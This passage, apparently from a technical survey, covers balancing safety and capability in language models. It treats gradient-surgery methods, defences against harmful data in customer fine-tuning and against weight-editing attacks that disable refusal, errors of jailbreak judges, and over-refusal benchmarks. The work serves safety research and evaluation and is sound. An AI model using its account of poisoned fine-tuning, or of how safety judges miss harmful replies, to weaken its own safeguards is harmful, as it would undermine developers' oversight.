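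Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to neural networks in 2018. MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients and steps in the opposite direction. In the example, this average is (−2, 4), with a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on the skill, and both losses initially fall at the same rate. If the shortest average is zero, no small step lowers every loss, and MGDA stops.

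Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) in 2021. It starts from the average gradient and searches for a nearby direction that makes the slowest-falling loss fall as fast as possible. The result can differ from the average gradient by at most c times that gradient's length, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the average (0, 5) in the example becomes (−2.5, 5). The permitted change shrinks to zero along with the average gradient, so CAGrad settles where the average loss is flat, as ordinary training does.

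| Method | Combined gradient | Weights on S and D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 10) | 1 and 1 |
| PCGrad | (−5, 15) | 2 and 1.5 |
| MGDA | (−2, 4) | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−2.5, 5) | 0.75 and 0.5 |

Training on the plain sum eventually reaches (1, −2), where both losses are zero, so gradient surgery can only change the path training takes in this example. It could find a better model than a weighted sum does only on a harder problem.

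### The dispute in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning trains one network for several tasks at once. Many researchers reported that special optimisers for it, such as PCGrad, beat minimising the plain sum of the losses. Kurin and colleagues retested several of these optimisers in a common set-up, on image benchmarks and up to 50 simulated robot tasks. They gave every method ordinary protections against overfitting, such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping. No special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, and the special optimisers were often much slower. With 40 image tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum to pass through the data once.

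In 2022, Xin and colleagues similarly argued that tuning the weights in the sum is enough to match the special optimisers, both in training and on new data.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimisers had looked better because they reduce overfitting. Without added protections against overfitting, the plain sum and most of the special optimisers quickly brought the training loss on all 40 tasks close to its minimum, so the tasks hardly conflicted on the training data. The plain sum overfitted sooner, but stopping training earlier gave comparable accuracy.

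One reason PCGrad overfits less is that it can stop early. With two tasks, it stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed, because the projections then remove both of them completely. In the earlier two-weight example with a global conflict, the gradients are exactly opposed at every best compromise. A PCGrad run that reaches the compromise with a safety loss of 0.14 and a domain loss of 1.61 stays there, while training on the plain sum continues to a loss of 0.4545 on each goal. Neither model is better on both goals, but a researcher who compared single runs could conclude that one method is better when the two runs only reached different trade-offs.

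The theoretical case against weighted sums is that they can miss part of the Pareto front. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, illustrate this with a front that is concave, meaning that it bulges towards higher losses in the middle. A model with one weight x shows how this happens:

S = 1 − exp(−(x − 1)²)

D = 1 − exp(−(x + 1)²)

Between −1 and 1, raising x always lowers S and raises D, so every x in that range is Pareto-optimal. Both losses are 0.63 at x = 0, while at either end one loss is 0 and the other is 0.98. Whatever the weights, the weighted average of the two losses is at most 0.49 at one of the ends, so no weighted sum has its minimum at x = 0. The two gradients are exactly opposed at x = 0, so PCGrad and MGDA would stay there if they started there.

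In Lin and colleagues' example, 100 runs with random loss weights missed the concave part of the Pareto front, and MGDA found only compromises near the middle. Their method divides the space of losses into sectors and searches for one Pareto-optimal model in each, and 10 runs produced a well-spread set. The method amounts to a weighted sum of the losses with weights that adapt during training.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that such gaps are common in linear networks with one shared hidden layer narrower than the number of tasks. Their proof covers the two extreme widths, a single hidden unit and one unit fewer than there are tasks. The achievable scores form several curved surfaces, and weighted sums can miss balanced compromises where these surfaces meet. With a single hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front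 if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can make every pair of tasks non-negatively correlated. For randomly chosen tasks, this becomes much less likely as the number of tasks grows, with the probability falling very quickly.

An experiment on three tasks from a robotics dataset, using a network with a single hidden unit, confirmed the gap. The results of 100,000 random weightings clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, which favour one or two tasks, while the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) found a balanced compromise in the interior.

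But the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap with only two tasks. Two tasks have only one correlation, and flipping one sign can always make it non-negative, so weighted sums reach the whole front. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the front is a single point, which any positive weights reach. A language model with one safety loss and one domain loss is not a linear network, so its front could still have concave parts, but this proof does not show that it does.

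The theory and the experiments are compatible. If all the weights are positive and training finds the lowest possible weighted sum, the result is Pareto-optimal, so no optimiser can find a model that dominates it. Surgery can then only find other Pareto-optimal models that weighted sums miss. It can find a dominating model only where ordinary training got stuck at a poor one, and Kurin and colleagues found no sign of this on their benchmarks. Hu and colleagues object that the theory supporting Xin and colleagues' experiments assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they do not dispute the experiments themselves.

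Developers also have simpler ways to reach a gap. One is to rescale the losses, using a result from Toure and colleagues. Replacing S with −log(1 − S) and D with −log(1 − D) turns the losses above into (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². The same models remain Pareto-optimal, and the plain sum of the new losses is lowest at x = 0. Hu and colleagues instead suggest choosing between two trained models at random for each input, which puts the expected losses on the straight line between the two models' losses. In the example, choosing evenly between the two ends gives an expected loss of 0.49 on each goal, lower than the 0.63 at x = 0.

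### SafeGrad and poisoned training data

Safety researchers have used gradient surgery mainly to protect a model during fine-tuning on a customer's data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed for a company that fine-tunes its aligned model on such data, some of which may be harmful. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient on the customer's data and another on a small set of trusted safety examples. If they conflict, it projects only the customer's gradient, then adds the safety gradient multiplied by a weight ρ, which is 1 by default.

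Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients while varying the harmful share of the customer's data. It fell from 0.02 with no harmful data to −0.05 with a quarter, −0.09 with half and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. The gradients were nearly perpendicular in every case, at most 99° apart.

In the main experiment, Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples that mixed a sentiment classification task with a varying share of harmful answers. The methods that needed safety data received 100 examples of it. The table shows the percentage of replies to 1,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

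| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad kept the model safe at every level of contamination, while data mixing protected it less as contamination rose. Sentiment accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% for all three methods, so this task shows almost no trade-off between safety and competence. On GSM8K, averaged over the five levels, the model solved 66.2% of problems and gave 3.8% unsafe replies with SafeGrad, compared with 56.2% and 20.9% with data mixing.

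SafeGrad differs from data mixing in its safety loss as well as its projection. Its loss penalises the model when its next-word probabilities on harmful prompts move away from the original model's (a KL divergence), while the ordinary safety loss only rewards the words of one sample refusal. With 20% harmful data, data mixing gave 32.7% unsafe replies, surgery with the ordinary safety loss gave 11.7%, and the full method gave 4.4%. The new loss therefore accounts for about 7 of the 28 percentage points between data mixing and SafeGrad.

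The new loss matters far more when safety data is scarce. With 10% harmful data and ten safety examples, 31.5% of replies were unsafe after surgery with the ordinary loss, compared with 4.6% with the new one. Projection can protect only the behavior that the safety gradient captures, and ten sample refusals evidently cover too little of it.

It is not clear that surgery explains the other 21 points either, because the two methods also give safety different weights. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others is roughly a weighted sum with ρ = 0.1, whereas SafeGrad starts from ρ = 1. By the same algebra as for PCGrad, its projection then raises the weight on safety to

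ρ + |cos φ| · ‖g_user‖ / ‖g_safety‖

where g_user is the gradient on the customer's data. With a cosine of −0.05 and gradients of equal length, the weight rises only from 1 to 1.05. The projection would matter more if the safety gradient were much shorter, which is plausible once the model already refuses reliably. A customer gradient 20 times as long would double the weight.

When Yi and colleagues varied SafeGrad's ρ from 0.5 to 100, unsafe replies fell from 4.4% to as little as 3.4%, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. They did not tune the share of safety examples for data mixing in the same way, or train on the KL loss without a projection. Lisa, which alternates between training on customer data and on safety data, did worse than data mixing above 5% contamination. This suggests that the schedule of safety training isn't the only thing that matters, though Lisa also adds a penalty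 that limits how far the weights move.

The conflict in these experiments is between harmful answers and refusals, not between safety and a legitimate skill. Filtering out the harmful examples would remove it. With clean data, the cosine similarity is 0.02, so gradient surgery has little to correct on average.

### How often the gradients conflict

Yi and colleagues' figure for clean data seems to contradict *NeuronGuard*, which reports opposed gradients in a large fraction of steps on the same sentiment task. NeuronGuard defends against attackers who edit a model's weights or activations to switch off refusal. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly finds the 5% of neurons in each layer that best predict whether a prompt is harmful, sets them to zero, and trains the model to refuse without them.

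Part of the discrepancy could come from how the two papers summarise the gradients. The average cosine can be near zero even when many of the individual values are negative. For example, if the cosines at individual steps were normally distributed around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third would be negative.

The two safety losses also train for different behavior. SafeGrad's KL loss trains an aligned model to keep behaving as it did, and both this loss and its gradient are zero when training starts. NeuronGuard trains a new ability, refusing with important neurons switched off, and keeps changing which neurons it removes. That probably requires larger and more disruptive changes to the weights. The models also differ, since the NeuronGuard measurement comes from an 8B Llama model and Yi and colleagues' default is a 4B Gemma model. Measuring both safety losses on one model,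 at the same training steps, would separate these explanations.

NeuronGuard also uses gradient surgery, but at each step it projects only one of the two conflicting gradients, chosen at random. It reports that removing any component of the method raised the attack success rate or lowered accuracy, and one of the versions it tested minimises the plain sum of the losses. This is a more direct test of surgery than Yi and colleagues', but it compares surgery with only one weighted sum, in which the weights are equal. The study varied the weight on safety only for the full method.

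### Protecting general abilities during safety training

SafeGrad protects safety while a model learns a task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect general abilities while a model learns to refuse. Their method is called OGPSA, for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. By default, it computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones, then converts them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. Each safety gradient g becomes

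g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, but OGPSA always projects the safety gradient. OGPSA therefore also removes parts of that gradient that would have improved general abilities.

The justification is a first-order approximation. A small change Δ in the weights changes a reference loss by about g_ref · Δ, where g_ref is the gradient of that loss, so the loss stays nearly constant when Δ is at right angles to g_ref. Among these directions, −g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest. Sun and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only for small weight changes and only for the chosen reference losses.

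Curvature can break the guarantee even in the two-weight example with a global conflict. At the domain specialist, (0, 1), the domain gradient is zero, so there is nothing to project away. One safety step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (1, 0.9) and raises the domain loss from 0 to 0.55. Taking smaller steps and recomputing the reference gradients more often reduce this problem. In an experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), recomputing U every five steps raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 1.6% to 3.4%. With U computed only once, accuracy was 1.5%.

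Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. They compared OGPSA with three other remedies: averaging the weights from before and after safety training, using LoRA, and mixing in 10,000 general examples. The table, calculated from their scores, gives one average for four safety tests and another for six general tests.

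| Method | Llama safety | Llama general | Qwen safety | Qwen general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Safety training alone | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Merging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| General data | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

OGPSA's results are the strongest evidence for gradient surgery in safety training. On Qwen, OGPSA beats merging and data mixing on both the safety and general averages. On Llama, it is 7 to 11 points safer than those methods and at most 0.3 points worse on the general tests. Most of the general ability lost in ordinary safety training was therefore avoidable.

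A well-tuned alternative might not have lost more. The merged models come from a single linear average, and giving the safety-trained model more weight would have made them safer. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for full training. The higher rate may explain why LoRA damaged general ability so badly when Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 updates did not.

The data mixture is a weighted sum of the safety and general losses, with one fixed weight. The general examples are much longer than the safety examples, so they supply about 84% of the tokens in supervised training. If the loss averages over tokens, as is usual, safety has a weight of only about 16%. A mixture with more safety data might come closer to OGPSA's results.

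Sun and colleagues' headline measure, the average percentage change across all ten tests, exaggerates OGPSA's benefit. On Llama, the average is 19.7% for safety training alone and 33.0% for OGPSA. SimpleQA accuracy is only three percentage points higher with OGPSA (3.28% versus 0.28%), but this adds 15.8 points to the average because the starting model scored just 1.9%. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA would have the lower average.

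The projection may also protect a model's tendency to answer questions at all. When Sun and colleagues replaced the reference data with 200 GSM8K problems during supervised training of Qwen, SimpleQA accuracy rose from 0.8% to 3.4%, almost as high as with the usual reference data. Mathematics problems and the truthfulness examples both pair a question with a definite answer, so their gradients may mainly preserve this tendency rather than truthfulness. Training only on refusals could weaken it. The experiments did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, because they used only the harmful half of XSTest.

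OGPSA did not make refusals easier to break in the one optimised attack that Sun and colleagues tried. On Qwen, the attack success rate after supervised training was 26% with OGPSA and 32% without it. After DPO, it was 24% with OGPSA and 54% without it.

### PCGrad on attention heads

Cai and colleagues train only the attention heads with low conflict scores. They repeated their experiments with PCGrad, computing the gradient for general ability on the same MMLU questions they had used to score the heads. Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with PCGrad.

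| Model | Heads trained | General average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 36.8, 59.7 | 90.6, 89.8 |
| | Random quarter | 57.8, 60.2 | 94.4, 89.8 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 61.3, 64.8 | 92.6, 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 49.9, 74.1 | 88.7, 77.0 |
| | Random quarter | 70.5, 57.7 | 78.6, 74.6 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 73.3, 74.2 | 81.5, 80.4 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 26.1, 38.6 | 73.0, 58.9 |
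| | Random quarter | 30.9, 35.8 | 66.1, 65.9 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 32.5, 36.5 | 65.1, 65.4 |

When all of Llama's heads were trained, PCGrad recovered 23 points of general ability and lost less than one point of safety. On Qwen and Mistral, it lost 12 and 14 points of safety, so part of its gain there may just come from trading safety for general ability. PCGrad raised the general average and lowered the safety average in seven of the nine rows. In the other two, it raised both averages for Mistral's low-conflict heads and lowered both for a random quarter of Qwen's heads.

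PCGrad also used MMLU questions, which ordinary training did not. When all heads were trained, Mistral's MMLU score rose from 47.0% before safety training to 53.1% with PCGrad, so the model probably learned something from the questions beyond their effect on the projection. Adding the same questions to ordinary training at several weights would show how much the projection contributes, but Cai and colleagues did not run this baseline.

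### The cost of surgery and an alternative

Gradient surgery needs a separate gradient for each goal, which takes more time and memory. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, about half of it for the KL loss. OGPSA recomputes its reference gradients only occasionally. In supervised training, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, while safety training alone took 1 hour 49 minutes and data mixing took 4 hours 5 minutes.

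Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, try to avoid most of this extra computation by choosing the training data in advance. They use a small model to compute the gradient of each medical, legal or financial example and compare it with an average gradient from 300 to 500 general examples. They favour examples whose gradients are nearly at right angles to that average, then train a larger model on them in the ordinary way. They report that domain performance improved and general abilities were maintained or improved, for models of up to 14 billion weights.

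The selection score is the same for a cosine of 0.5 as for one of −0.5, so selection can reject examples that would improve both the domain skill and general ability. Selection also cannot help when the conflicting examples are the ones that teach the skill, such as full answers to dangerous chemistry questions.

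## Whether the scores measure safety and competence

Every comparison of merging schemes, or of gradient surgery with weighted sums, depends on test scores. If a safety test counts nonsense as harmful, or a mathematics test rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, the scores can show a trade-off that has little to do with the model's safety or skill. Such errors can also hide a real one.

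Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues studied this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets. The models were the 1B version of Llama 3.2, the 8B version of Llama 3.1, and Qwen 3 in its 4B and 8B sizes. Four of the datasets have checkable answers: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard accuracy score. For each model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, for a total of 80 training runs. Each run lasted five epochs, with a checkpoint after each epoch.

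They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests: 1,200 from two parts of the BeaverTails collection, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or not. A second classifier, released with SORRY-Bench, assessed whether the reply complied with the request. The researchers also used GPT-2 to measure the replies' perplexity as a rough check of coherence.

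Accuracy rose during training for nearly all models and tasks. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, and both 8B models ended about as safe as they had started. The harmfulness scores of the Qwen models trained on ARC and BoolQ instead swung widely.

### Incoherent replies

ARC's correct answers are single letters and BoolQ's are single words, and models trained on them often answered safety prompts in the same way. One Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe even though it offered no help.

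Such errors can account for most of a score. Llama Guard rated 27.0% of the Qwen-4B model's replies as harmful before fine-tuning, 8.5% after training on GSM8K and 48.7% after training on ARC. Much of the apparent harm from ARC is probably judge error, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard called many single-letter replies unsafe. SafeLoRA, which projects part of the update onto the alignment update, lowered the rate after ARC training to as little as 4.5%. But the researchers also noticed that SafeLoRA made replies more coherent after training on ARC and BoolQ, at least in the Llama models. A method can therefore appear to restore safety when it has mainly made replies more coherent.

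Incoherence can also make a model look safer. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports attack success rates of 0% to 2% on HarmBench for merges made with TIES, DARE and another method, compared with 8% for its own method. The merges with the lowest rates had lost basic reasoning ability and gave incoherent or empty replies, which the HarmBench classifier did not flag. An empty reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the merge preserved the safety parent's judgment.

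So the same nonsensical response can count as harmful under Llama Guard and harmless under the HarmBench classifier. If the score is the share of requests refused, as in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, a nonsensical response lowers the score because it is not a refusal. But a model so damaged that it refuses everything gets a perfect safety score under all of these measures.

Broken merges made up 7 of the 22 that Lee and colleagues tested, which is enough to affect comparisons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of replies to safety prompts. This would expose many broken models, but not one that repeats a phrase endlessly, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. It also wouldn't expose a model that refuses everything in fluent English. Counting refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and unusable replies separately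 would cover all of these cases.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Let a be the true share of harmful replies, t the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

measured ASR = t · a + f · (1 − a)

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. On a set of 400 replies, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and the best judge 92.3% of the time. A second set contained 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people labelled 73 of them harmful. On this set, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate. Its other scores imply that it flagged 55 of the harmful replies and 30 of the 257 harmless ones, so t is about 0.75 and f about 0.12. The measured ASR would be 26%, compared with a true value of 22%.

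If t and f are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is (t − f) times the true gap. With these values, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 6, but the safer model still looks safer. But the order can reverse if merging changes the style of a model's replies. Suppose model A has a true ASR of 10%, but its unusual replies raise f to 0.4, while model B has a true ASR of 30% and the usual f. The measured rates would be about 44% for A and 31% for B. Mu's replies came from ordinary chat models, so the error rates for merged models are unknown.

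Judges' error rates shift under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and a version of Llama Guard, did only slightly better than chance on average. This test was unusually hard because the first judge had already filtered out most plain refusals. But false alarms matter a great deal when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 independent harmless replies will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

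Judges may also be weakest in the specialist fields where developers most want to merge updates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. A model merged for finance or medicine could therefore give dangerous professional advice without its measured ASR rising.

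### Disagreement between safety tests

Safety scores can differ even when the replies are coherent. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Alpaca runs, where incoherence was unlikely, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness because models sometimes answered a harmful request harmlessly. The two scores agreed less in smaller models. For the 1B Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose overall, so a researcher could report that further training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which score they used.

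*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same research group, also measured compliance separately from the harm in the reply. After fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, a small Llama model complied with more SORRY-Bench requests, but when it complied with requests for hate speech, the average toxicity of its replies changed little. A Mistral model's replies became more toxic. Compliance also varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, otherwise identical training of the Llama model gave a compliance rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

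The choice of requests can also reverse a conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the 8B Llama model on GSM8K, it was much less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on the BeaverTails requests chosen for clearly harmful intent. All of these tests use fixed requests, and Ma, Shi and colleagues found that safety on fixed requests does not predict resistance to adaptive attacks.

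### How checkpoint selection changes SafeLoRA's cost

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate checkpoint from ordinary LoRA with the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the share of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful.

| Task | Model | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
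| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 9.7%, 9.4% | 35.8%, 11.2% | 31.1%, 5.7% | 32.7%, 7.2% |
| | Llama-8B | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| | Qwen-4B | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| | Qwen-8B | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 71.0%, 5.1% | 81.6%, 5.9% |
| Science10k | Llama-1B | 26.1%, 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 46.3%, 6.0% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| | Llama-8B | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
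| | Qwen-4B | 29.5%, 27.0% | 75.3%, 14.2% | 76.8%, 8.3% | 76.8%, 8.3% |
| | Qwen-8B | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

For both Llama models, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoints show the trade-off described earlier, but the Qwen results vary with the task. On GSM8K, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint for each Qwen model beat LoRA on both scores.

The size of the trade-off also depends on which checkpoint a researcher reports. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, the safest checkpoint is 19 points less accurate than LoRA. The most accurate checkpoint loses less than one point and still halves the harmfulness score. On Science10k, however, the same model's most accurate checkpoint is both less accurate and less safe than LoRA.

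The safety comparison is biased towards SafeLoRA, because its safest checkpoint was selected from many, while the LoRA checkpoint was chosen only for accuracy. One of LoRA's other checkpoints may have been just as safe. The study also used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so it can't show whether SafeLoRA made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

### Over-refusal as a third score

Suppose merge A has an ASR of 10% and solves 70% of mathematics problems, while merge B has an ASR of 12% and solves 69%. A dominates B on these two scores. But if A refuses 40% of harmless questions about medicines and B refuses 5%, neither dominates the other on all three scores, and a pharmacist would prefer B.

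*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, most of which differ from a safe one by a few words, to catch models that answer everything. With its original system message, the 70B Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without the message, the figures fell to 14% and 16%. A 7B Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with highly unsafe ones. GPT-4 did well on both sets, fully refusing 6% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

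XSTest has become easy for newer models, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones and kept those that a panel of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, to which they added 600 harmful ones as a check. A hard subset consists of the roughly 1,000 prompts that were refused by at least three leading models.

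This selection could distort the hard subset. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the panel are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Leading models are especially likely to refuse those prompts, so they could be much more common in the hard subset unless a later check removed them. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal would then be correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether over-refusal and safety are correlated. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful replies across 21 models. Cui and colleagues counted only refusals as safe, so a general tendency to refuse raises both of their scores. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted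 harmless answers to harmful prompts as safe.

One unusual model, Airavata, also brings Al Hasan and Biswas's correlation closer to zero. It refused 41% of harmless prompts but still gave harmful replies to 12% of toxic ones. Several other models fit a trade-off. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave almost no harmful replies, while a 7B DeepSeek model refused 0.3% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 30% of toxic ones. But Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both refusals of harmless prompts and harmful replies, so low over-refusal does not require unsafe behaviour on these prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) likewise reduced false refusals by changing the structure of the safety-training replies, without a consistent loss of safety.

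Over-refusal is also easier to measure consistently than harm. The scores from Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful replies. Researchers should report over-refusal separately, because averaging it with other safety scores can hide it. *MergeBench* includes XSTest among its four safety tests and scores the other three by refusal. A model that refuses everything would get 44% on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, and 100% on the other three if every prompt in them calls for refusal, for a plain average of 86%.

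### Competence that a single test misses

A domain test can overstate how much an update improves competence. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.9% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and 68.5% after it. Cai and colleagues measured 87.4% for the same model without fine-tuning. The software that extracted final answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests probably missed many of the original model's correct ones, and they acknowledge that differences in format may have lowered their scores. Much of the apparent gain in mathematics may therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the format the test expects.

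The same test also cannot measure what the update removes in other areas. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that scores for general abilities fell by 33 points on average.

| Training | Trained skill, before and after | Another ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
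| Mathematics (8 models) | Competition problems solved: 11.3%, 56.0% | Instructions followed: 71.3%, 52.7% |
| Coding (8 models) | Programming problems solved: 20.1%, 55.5% | Questions answered in conversation: 95.9%, 62.2% |
| Nutrition (3 models) | Average error in estimates: 35.3, 16.4 | Non-food input recognised: 98.8%, 22.6% |

A plot of attack success against competition mathematics would show none of the losses in the last column. Some of these losses are formatting habits. For example, a nutrition model responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. The losses also do not necessarily reflect incompatible goals. When Tang, Hua and colleagues gave each original model its specialist's answer in the prompt, the pairs with a mathematics specialist solved 53.8% of the competition problems and followed 69.8% of the instructions. This method requires running two models, so the result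 doesn't show that one set of weights can do both.

The losses vary with the kind of training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting after continued pre-training on a domain. In *MergeBench*, merged models forgot less than jointly trained models, keeping more of the base model's general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation ability, especially with small merge coefficients. But joint training generally gave better results on the trained tasks, so a comparison limited to those tasks would favour it and leave out its greater loss of other abilities.

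## How to draw and compare trade-off curves

A comparison of merging schemes can be unfair even when the scores are valid. Chen and Kwok point out that most schemes produce one model. Most papers therefore publish one result per scheme, so one scheme can look better than another when their results are different points on the same trade-off curve. Drawing the curves solves this problem, but it requires deciding which settings to search, how much of a difference is noise, and how to summarise a curve in a number.

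### Plot the parents first

The Llama-3-8B merges by Ma, Liu and colleagues show why a plot should include the parent models. Here safety is 100 minus the attack success rate on HarmBench, and competence is accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Safety | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 78.5 | 81.05 |
| Mathematics parent | 58.0 | 79.00 |
| Model Stock | 64.0 | 59.67 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.5 | 54.59 |
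| LED-Merging | 79.0 | 49.89 |

A plot without the parents would show the trade-off among the three merges, but not that the safety parent dominates both Model Stock and task arithmetic.

The sweep should also include the settings that return the parent models. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 for the safety update and 0 for the mathematics update returns the safety parent exactly. The scheme's reachable front therefore includes a model that scores 5 points higher on safety and 26 points higher on accuracy than the published task arithmetic merge. The published search could not find this model because it used one scaling term for both updates. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by starting each guided search with the settings that return each parent.

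Comparing the parents' scores also shows whether the competence test suits the question. On GSM8K, the mathematics parent is slightly worse than the safety parent, so there is no gain in skill for a merge to preserve. On the harder MATH test, the mathematics parent leads by 12 points, and a plot using that test would put both parents on the front.

### Give every scheme the same search

Each scheme should get the same number of trial merges, scored on the same prompts. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' comparison, Model Stock had no settings to tune, task arithmetic had one, and TIES and LED-Merging had several. A scheme with more settings to try has more chances both to find a good model and to score well by luck.

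Even with the same number of trials, some schemes are searched more thoroughly than others. A hundred merges can test 100 values of a single coefficient, but a grid over four settings can test only about three values of each. Plotting the quality of the front against the number of merges tried reveals this problem. If a scheme's front is still improving when the budget runs out, its final result depends partly on the search, not only on the scheme. Agarwal and colleagues publish such curves for nearly equal budgets, with 100 merges for random search and 100 plus 4 to 18 starting points for guided search.

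### How much of a difference is noise

If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests, the standard error of an ASR measured on n independent prompts is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For an ASR of 20%:

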